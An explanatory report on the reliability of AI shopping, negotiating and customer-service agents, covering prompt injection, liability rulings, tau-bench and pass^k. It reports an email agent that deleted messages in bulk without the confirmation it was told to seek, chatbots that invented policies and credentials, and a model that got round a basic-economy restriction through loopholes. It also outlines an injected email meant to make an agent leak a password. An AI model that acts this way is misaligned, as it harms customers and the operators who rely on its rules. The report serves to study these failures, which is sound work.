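# The safety and reliability of AI agents that negotiate and serve customers

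## What these agents do and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model given a goal, tools and often a memory, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, but an agent can also look up the order and send the money back. Companies and individuals now use agents in commerce to answer customers, shop for buyers, negotiate deals and set prices. In each of these jobs, the agent commits someone's money or makes promises on their behalf, often without a person checking each step, and the other party may want something quite different.

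An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, use the word for both a consumer who sends an agent to shop and a business that uses one to deal with its customers. The counterparty is the customer, supplier or other agent that the agent deals with. The labels are easy to mix up in customer service. Even when an airline's agent is helping a passenger, the airline is the principal and the passenger is the counterparty.

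### Where they work in 2026

Large retailers run agents that talk to their customers. Walmart's Sparky finds products and helps with orders, and Amazon's Rufus can watch a product's price and buy it when the price falls far enough, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Home Depot extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores in August. Walmart has said that Sparky's users spend 35% more per order than its average customer, but people who already planned to spend more may be more likely to use it. Smaller firms can buy an agent from companies such as Sierra and Decagon, which adapt other developers' models for particular uses.

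Published figures on shopping agents can seem contradictory because they measure different things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that traffic from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this counts people who click on a link and then shop for themselves. Agents that place the order are much rarer. They made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in such orders. In *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, Landymore (2026) compared that figure with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier, of which it is about 0.05%.

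Even so, orders placed by agents are growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that on the network of merchants that use Forter, a fraud-prevention company, agents placed 197 times as many orders in Cyber Week as in the previous year's peak season. More than half of the latest week's agent orders came from Muse, an assistant that Meta introduced only in September. Retailers disagree about whether to allow these agents. Amazon banned Muse, while the e-commerce platform Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026).

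Negotiating agents work mostly in business purchasing. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, list Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, whose systems manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. Walmart uses agents to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Agents appeal to big companies because many of their supplier relationships are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Some agents also serve individuals. FishBargain, for example, haggles for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

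Airlines, hotels and online sellers have used software to set prices for years. A newer practice is to give the decision to a language model, which can also read about rivals and reason about them in words. The best-documented cases so far are simulated markets and a few small real shops, including one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its own model run in Project Vend.

### The parts of an agent

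The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. Its developer has already trained it, and it ordinarily does not change while the agent works. The agent's other three parts are a system prompt, tools and a memory. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any other text. It may include the agent's role, a minimum price, or a service policy (the written rules a customer-service agent must follow, for example on refunds). The tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. The memory is a store of notes outside the model, from which the software can fetch text in later conversations.

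*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of an agent work together. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle. The software combines the system prompt, the customer's message and any relevant notes from memory, and passes them to the model. The model may output a reply or a call to a tool, such as one that looks up the order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which may now call the refund tool. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model only writes text, and the surrounding software carries out the tool calls, including the one that issues the refund.

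A rule, such as a spending limit, can be part of the system prompt or the payment software. The model processes a limit in the system prompt along with the rest of its input, and usually, but not always, follows it. If the limit is in the payment software, it holds whatever the model writes. OpenAI's "Wallet", announced in November 2026, gives an agent access to a customer's payment card within limits that the customer sets. These limits prevent overspending, but they don't stop the agent from making a foolish purchase under the limit.

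It also follows that instructions and information reach the model by the same route. A prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reader's agent to stop its current task and send the mailbox password to a stranger. They use the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel to the outside. A customer service agent's job involves all three, because it holds order records, reads whatever customers send, and writes back.

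Another important party is the operator, the firm that runs the agent and can change it. An airline with its own service agent may be both operator and principal. With Muse, the shopper is the principal and Meta is the operator. Muse is free to use, and Landymore notes that Meta hopes to cover its cost with fees on the purchases Muse makes. Meta therefore earns money when the user buys something, but the user may sometimes be better off not buying.

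### The arithmetic of a bargain

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used lamp and a buyer would pay as much as $70. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still deal. The gap between them, $70 − $40 = $30, is the surplus, and any price *p* within the gap divides it. The buyer gains 70 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40, which always add up to 30. At a price of $45, the buyer gets $25 of the surplus, or 83%, and the seller gets $5. At $55, they split it evenly.

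Haggling over the price thus only moves money from one side to the other. Failing to agree destroys value, since both sides lose their part of the $30. A price outside the gap leaves one side worse off than no deal would. At $38, for example, the seller is $2 worse off than if they had kept the lamp. Economists call such deals individually irrational, and agents do accept them. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. Although the prompts gave the models the formulas for their own profit, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% among the strongest models, so this particular error may well become less common as firms move to better models.

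A subtler problem, which will probably last longer, is that an agent can bargain badly without its principal noticing. Neither side normally knows the other's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If the buyer's agent reveals that its limit is $70, the seller can ask for $69 and expect to get it. If the agent pays $65, its principal sees a purchase within budget and can't tell that the seller would have taken $40.

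### Four failures and who pays for them

Agents often fail even when they have no opponent. When the card company Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, making 15 trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents did not ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Shahidi and colleagues attribute such errors to people being unable to fully spell out what they want and agents misreading what people do spell out. Both problems get worse as more things matter to the decision, which is why selling a house is easier to delegate than choosing one.

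The failures that need a name of their own are those in which the interests of the parties pull apart.

An agent is exploited when a counterparty gets something from it that its principal would not have agreed to. An agent can also exploit a person in the same way. Exploitation can happen through prompt injection or through ordinary persuasion, such as an invented rival offer, a false claim to a discount, or persistence. In the lamp example, a buyer's agent that settles at $65 has bargained badly but has not been exploited, because its principal would still have agreed to that price. A seller who talks the agent into paying $80 has exploited it, because the principal would have refused.

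A constraint violation occurs when an agent breaks a limit that its principal set, such as a budget, a minimum price or a rule in the service policy. This usually harms the principal, though a service agent that refuses a refund the policy allows harms the customer instead. Real cases can be hard to classify. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. This was a constraint violation if he had given the agent a budget, but if he had one in mind and didn't mention it, he had failed to specify what he wanted. A third possibility is that his instructions conflicted, which the founder of the company that supplied the agent told CBS News can cause such things.

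In this report, an outcome is unfair when some people keep getting worse terms for a reason they did not choose and cannot see, such as having a weaker model act for them. A lopsided split is not enough by itself, since the seller who got $5 of the $30 may have wanted a quick sale and been content. It is unfair if sellers with one kind of agent regularly get $5 while sellers with another kind regularly get $20, and nobody in the first group knows it. This harms the people represented by weaker agents, or customers who face a strong agent without one of their own.

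Collusion differs from the other three in that the principals gain, at buyers' expense. Rival sellers hold their prices above the competitive level, either by explicit agreement or, in tacit collusion, without one. Suppose two shops can each supply the lamp for $40 and competition would keep the price at $45. If both hold it at $65, a buyer who values the lamp at $70 gains $5 instead of $25. A second buyer, who would have paid up to $60, goes without, and the $20 of surplus from that sale is lost. Because each shop's profit goes up, neither principal has much reason to check what its agent is doing.

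### What time changes

The simplest way to test an agent is to give it one task in one conversation, score the result, and erase everything before the next task. This keeps the scores comparable, but it also removes most of what distinguishes an agent after six months of work from the same agent on its first day. An agent's behaviour can change over time in four ways, which need different remedies.

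Every message and tool result adds to the text that the model must take into account. As the conversation grows, an early instruction can lose influence, or disappear if the software shortens old text to make room. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an agent working on her email to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages in bulk without asking. Stewart Gloster and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of her inbox. A trial on twenty emails might have gone perfectly. A longer negotiation also gives a stubborn counterparty more attempts, and a test that stops after a few exchanges records only the agent's first refusals.

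An agent with memory can carry mistakes from one conversation to the next. Suppose a service agent wrongly gives a customer 20% off and saves a note that this customer gets 20% off. In later conversations, the agent treats the note as fact and keeps giving the discount. A planted instruction can persist in the same way if the agent writes it into its notes. Running more tests will not reveal these failures if the agent starts each test with an empty memory.

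Counterparties learn from dealing with an agent, even if the agent doesn't change. A customer who finds that mentioning a lawyer produces a refund will mention a lawyer again, and may tell others. That trick works on only some human clerks, but a firm's agent is usually the same model with the same prompt in every conversation, so anyone can exploit a weakness once one customer has found it. Test scripts, however, tend to simulate a customer who has never dealt with the agent before. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade, and compare it to the way some websites tailor their content to trick search rankings. The mix of counterparties can also shift quickly. In early September 2026, only 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network came from agents that operate a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would; by late November,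 it was 80%. A shop that tested its systems in the summer against the agents common then would have met mostly different ones by Black Friday.

Finally, the terms of trade can change when the operator changes the model or its instructions, perhaps for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as cost. In Liang and Xu's experiments, when the best models of two developers negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. For the lamp, that would be about $2 to $5 of the $30 surplus, with no change in either side's reservation price. Instructions mattered even more. How patient the prompts told each side to be about delay explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced.

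An agent's behaviour can change over the course of its deployment. Some changes are deliberate, as when a firm rewrites its refund policy and wants its agent to behave differently. Drift is a change that nobody decided on. For example, a company might switch to a cheaper model and find months later that it has been paying suppliers more. The higher prices are drift because the company didn't decide on them, even though it chose the model. Its test scores came from the old model, and retesting the agent in single conversations would reveal the difference only if the tests measured how the surplus was divided as well as whether the agents reached a deal.

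## Air Canada's chatbot and who answers for a wrong answer

An agent can cost a customer money in a single conversation by getting a rule wrong, even if neither side haggles or tries to trick the other. The best-known legal decision on such a mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked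 to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that it did not consider requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused to pay. In February 2023, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Nearly three months had passed by then, and anyone who asked the same question in that time may have received the same answer.

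Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have covered information from a human clerk. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often retell his description as the airline's own claim.

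Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that it was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

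The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its site more than another, or check one against the other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare for a last-minute flight. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

### How an agent comes to invent a rule

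The decision does not establish why the chatbot gave that answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been a scripted program with an out-of-date reply. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy "fabricated", but the evidence does not establish that.

There is no such doubt about Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the policy as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The policy did not exist, and Sam was a bot. Some users reported cancelling their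 subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised and wrote that the company was investigating a bug.

A language model produces text that plausibly follows from the text it has received. When a customer asks why they keep getting logged out, a security policy is a very plausible answer because many companies have one, but nothing in this process checks whether this company does. PYMNTS calls the result a confabulation, meaning that the system has no answer and generates one that fits. The invented policy is stated as confidently as a real one, so the customer has no way to tell them apart.

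Firms try to close the gap by having software search their own documents for passages related to the customer's question and give those passages to the model. Aesthetify, a German clinic company run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, said that its chatbot worked this way. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither man had completed specialist training, and in its next two replies the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

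Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the clinic's texts contained no false claim about the pair. The texts did advertise the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic. Possibly the search found those passages and the model attached the title to the wrong people. The company maintained that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error.

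An agent can also fail to follow a rule it has been given. If an airline's refund policy is unusual, for example, the model may describe the procedure that most companies use. A firm can fix a missing rule by adding it or by telling the agent to pass the question to a person. If the agent already had the rule, the firm needs to test how often the agent fails to follow it, which the benchmark Tau-bench measures.

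Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removes the word from the chatbot's replies. Like a spending limit in payment software, the filter works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. But it covers only one word, and the chatbot might next make up a price or a claim about a treatment's risks.

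### What the ruling settles

The tribunal's order required Air Canada to pay Moffatt and could be enforced like a court order, but it did not bind judges in later cases. In common-law countries such as Canada, courts must follow the rulings of the courts above them, and no courts sit below this tribunal. McKeen's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* (2024) notes that it hears small claims of up to $5,000. Another judge may still find Rivers's reasoning persuasive. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents the reasoning as an incremental step from earlier law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools.

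Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defence as unproven. Another company might do better if it produced a contract clearly stating that only the written policy counts, or if it could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully, because negligence depends on the care a company took. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough.

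The ruling is less helpful for agents that make deals. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt then bought the tickets. Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to accept no less than $40 for a lamp, and the agent sells it for $30. The dispute is then over whether the shop must honour the sale, not whether the customer relied on a false statement about its policy. If a human clerk had made the sale, the shop would often be bound, because the law generally protects a customer who cannot see the limits an employer has set on someone who appears to have authority.

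Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the law to treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Under that rule, the shop would probably have to hand over the lamp and bear the $10 loss. *Moffatt* does not go that far. Rivers called the chatbot part of the website, a description better suited to software that gives information than to software that closes a sale.

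Suppose the customer tells the agent it must agree to whatever customers propose, and gets the lamp for $1. A claim for misrepresentation would probably fail, since it is hard to reasonably rely on an answer that one has engineered. A contract claim would also be weak, because common-law courts generally won't let a customer enforce an offer the customer knew was a mistake. A harder case is a customer who pleads and persists until the agent gives 60% off. People do the same with human clerks, and the shop may well have to honor the price. The German judges in the Aesthetify case expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions, because the questions put to the clinic's chatbot were neutral.

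### The courts in 2026

That case went further than *Moffatt* in other ways. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm found that the chatbot's replies were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct and were misleading under German unfair competition law. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, and noted how easily the company had fixed the fault after a complaint. They also held the company responsible for the contractor it had hired to build the chatbot.

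Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The court saw no evidence for this. It thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes, and added that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

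The consumer association did not have to find a patient who had lost money or prove that the company had been careless. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German decisions together as a sign that courts may effectively impose strict liability for chatbots, which holds a company responsible however careful it was. This fits the German case better than the Canadian one, in which negligence was part of the claim. The German ruling could still be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final as of June.

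Other German courts have ruled on AI statements that harmed people who were not customers. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content and held Google directly liable for false claims in them about companies. Google planned to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). These cases make it harder for a company to blame its software, but they concern reputations rather than refunds or contracts.

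DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the blame.

A right to compensation is worth less when the sums are small. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and still waited 15 months for $812.02. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) reports that in Switzerland, a chatbot of the provider GoMo led to a wrong bill, and the customer got 44 francs back only after weeks of dispute. Many people would give up on a claim for 44 francs. A firm whose agent makes the same small mistake with thousands of customers may therefore compensate very few of them, unless a regulator or a consumer association steps in.

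### The duty to disclose

Cursor's customers also complained that "Sam" had passed for a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. It need not be based in the EU. John (2026) reported in *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

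The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, interpret the duty to mean that customers must learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the label "assistant". The law makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission does not extend it to helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for human ones. It expects periodic reminders in complaints handling, where it sees a higher risk of misleading people. An unlabelled AI email from "Sam" would fall well short of these requirements, but the duty does not apply if an employee reviews an AI draft and sends it personally.

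Agents that book, buy or negotiate must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This helps a supplier know whose agent is making an offer, but it does little about wrong answers. Moffatt does not seem to have mistaken the chatbot for an employee, but still relied on it. Labeling a chatbot as AI could even help a company argue that the customer had fair warning, although the Hamm court rejected a version of that argument.

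The duty also does not cover exchanges between two agents if no person is meant to see the output, so a shopper's agent and a shop's agent could agree on a price without identifying themselves to each other. However, the Commission expects the shopper's agent to identify itself to the shopper at key steps, such as authorising a purchase, including when it has relied on another agent's output.

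## Tau-bench and the test of doing it right every time

A firm would like to find out before its customers do how often its agent breaks the rules. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released a test for this called *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The test puts agents to work on a simulated service desk and, after each conversation, checks what they did to the company's records.

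### A simulated service desk

A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more, and wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent has to find out what Davis wants, look up the order, tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and return the bottle.

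The agent works with a written service policy and tools that read and change a database of customers, products and orders. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that the customer doesn't have on file. Other rules, such as how many free bags an airline passenger gets, exist only in the policy text, so the agent can break them without seeing an error message.

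When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for required facts, here the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. Because Yao and colleagues worded each customer's instruction so that only one final database could be correct, no human has to judge the conversation.

GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. In just over half of a sample of its retail failures, it got a detail wrong, such as by picking the wrong lamp or quoting the wrong total. In another quarter it made the wrong decision, often because it had overlooked a rule, and in most of the rest it did only part of what the customer asked.

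Yao and colleagues also deleted the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so it had mostly been relying on common sense about how shops work. In the airline domain, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell by 22.4 points. So a firm with an ordinary returns policy could get good test results from an agent that makes little use of the policy, and discover the problem only when the policy changes.

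### Later versions and the scores of late 2026

In the original test, the customer only talks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode or restarting a phone. The simulated customer has tools for this, and the agent has to explain what to do. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, and the best models solved about half. When the researchers gave the agent control of the phone as well, GPT-4.1 did 18 points better and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did 25 points better. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding the customer through the steps.

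Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added banking tasks whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the relevant ones, and some of its tools are mentioned only in those documents. At launch, GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% even when the researchers gave it the right documents. Sierra also tested agents on simulated phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks on these calls, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of their gap with text models that answer without reasoning first.

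The recent scores below come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*, and Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. They are only roughly comparable with the launch scores, because testers use different models to simulate the customer and have corrected some of the tasks.

| Domain | Best score at launch | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|
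| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 79.9% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Telecom | about 50% (several models, 2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, late 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, late 2026) |

Models have essentially solved the telecom tasks but not the banking tasks. The airline scores are harder to interpret. In OpenRouter's October run, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, scored 68.0%, no better than the 71.1% of Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. Most of the leading models score within a few points of each other. It seems unlikely that they are all equally bad at airline service, so flaws in the test probably explain part of the fifth of tasks they fail.

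### Pass^k

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many models, publishes some of its test conversations. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow. GPT-4o mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this kind of inconsistency. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of coding, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. That is useful to a programmer who can pick the version that works, but a customer usually gets only one.) If the agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

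pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *c*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts, C(9, 8) / C(10, 8) = 9/45 = 0.2.

That looks harsh, but the score is accurate on average. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 chance of eight successes in a row. In ten attempts, it will sometimes succeed in all ten and score 1, and sometimes succeed in eight and score 0.02, but its average score over all possible results equals that probability. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 0.55 on average, which overstates the agent's reliability.

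Two agents with the same average success rate can have different values of pass^k. If the first agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. It also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 = 0.58.

With 1,000 requests a day spread evenly over the tasks, both agents make about 100 mistakes. The first agent's mistakes could occur in any task, so the operator needs a safeguard that covers every conversation, such as software that checks each refund against the rules before paying it. The second agent's mistakes all fall in half of the tasks. The operator can use the task-by-task results to identify that half, send those requests to staff, and let the agent handle the rest.

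Pass^k also matters when a customer can try again. If an agent grants a forbidden refund in 10% of conversations, a customer who starts eight fresh conversations has a 57% chance of getting it at least once. The customer therefore has a reason to keep asking, even though the agent's average score is 90%.

Real agents look more like the second pattern. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every retail task in 2024, its average of 61.2% would have implied a pass^8 of about 2%. The measured value was just under 25%, so it must have nearly always succeeded on some tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) gives newer figures for banking. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25.5% of first tries and had a pass^4 of 9.3%, while GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by the first-try success rate gives the chance that an agent that has just completed a task will complete it three more times in a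 row, which was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be reliable, even on the task demonstrated.

Consistency alone is not enough either, because an agent can be consistently wrong. On Princeton University's HAL leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that solves 32% of the tasks has the same overall consistency score as one that solves 81%. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated successes.

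### When a request arrives in pieces

Customers rarely state everything they want in their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of task and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and a simulated user then revealed at most one further detail per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt.

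Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over the conversation than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models that got all the pieces together in a list kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. On the task closest to an agent's work, writing the correct tool calls for a request, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%.

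Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each setting, which let them measure ability and reliability separately. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their bad runs became much worse. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the real details. A service agent that does this may send a refund to the wrong card, rather than just write a poor answer.

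Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn raised GPT-4o's average over four of the tasks only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when it received the full instruction at once. A single recap at the end raised the average to 76.6%, but Laban and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a chatbot cannot identify the last turn in advance. A service agent can identify when it is about to change a booking, so it could restate the whole request at that point and ask the customer to confirm it.

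It is less clear how much of this problem remains. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in May 2026 that even frontier models still did worse when a request came in pieces than when it came all at once. They trained small models to answer a piecemeal request as they would answer the complete one, which brought the models up to 92–100% of their single-turn performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail because they misread what users want, not because they lack the ability to do the task. If so, better training or conversation design should fix much of the problem.

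The telecom scores suggest the same, since agents now solve nearly all of those tasks in conversations that take dozens of turns. But the telecom policy specifies what to check and in what order, whereas Laban and colleagues gave their models no warning that more information was coming. A firm whose agent handles open-ended requests may still face the problem.

### The airline loophole

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed some airline tasks because it found two ways around the policy, according to its system card, the document that describes how Anthropic tested the model. The policy bans changes to basic economy tickets, and the answer key requires the agent to refuse them. But the policy also let any passenger upgrade to a higher cabin, and let passengers in higher cabins change their flights. So Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer, changed the flight, and sometimes planned to move the customer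 back down afterwards. In other conversations it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The model seemed to be acting out of sympathy. It wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning about a simulated customer who had to change travel dates because of a death in the family.

Anthropic's launch announcement, which the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes, called the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic's own system card was more critical and treated the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

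Both views have some merit. The customer pays for the upgrade, and the airline offers every step. But airlines sell basic economy cheaply because passengers can't change it, and the restriction does little if anyone can upgrade, change the flight and downgrade again. A human clerk might do this once for a grieving passenger, but an agent that has found the workaround may offer it to every customer who asks.

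The policy did little to distinguish loopholes from good service. In 2024, Yao and colleagues illustrated a correct answer with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy ticket and then proposes to cancel and rebook. The policy allows cancellation in some circumstances, so the two cases may well differ, but the example shows that the airline wants some workarounds.

Under a database comparison, an agent scores zero whether it found an unexpected loophole in the rules or never read them. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic fixed the loopholes and other errors in the tasks, the models scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The errors had hidden a ten-point difference, and Anthropic advised against using the original version to compare models.

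Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the airline wanted to prevent changes by any route, including indirect ones. Firms can do the same with little effort by writing down the purpose of each rule. But this works only for the purposes they think to write down, and a more capable model may find loopholes that no clerk has tried.

### Unreliable customers and wrong answer keys

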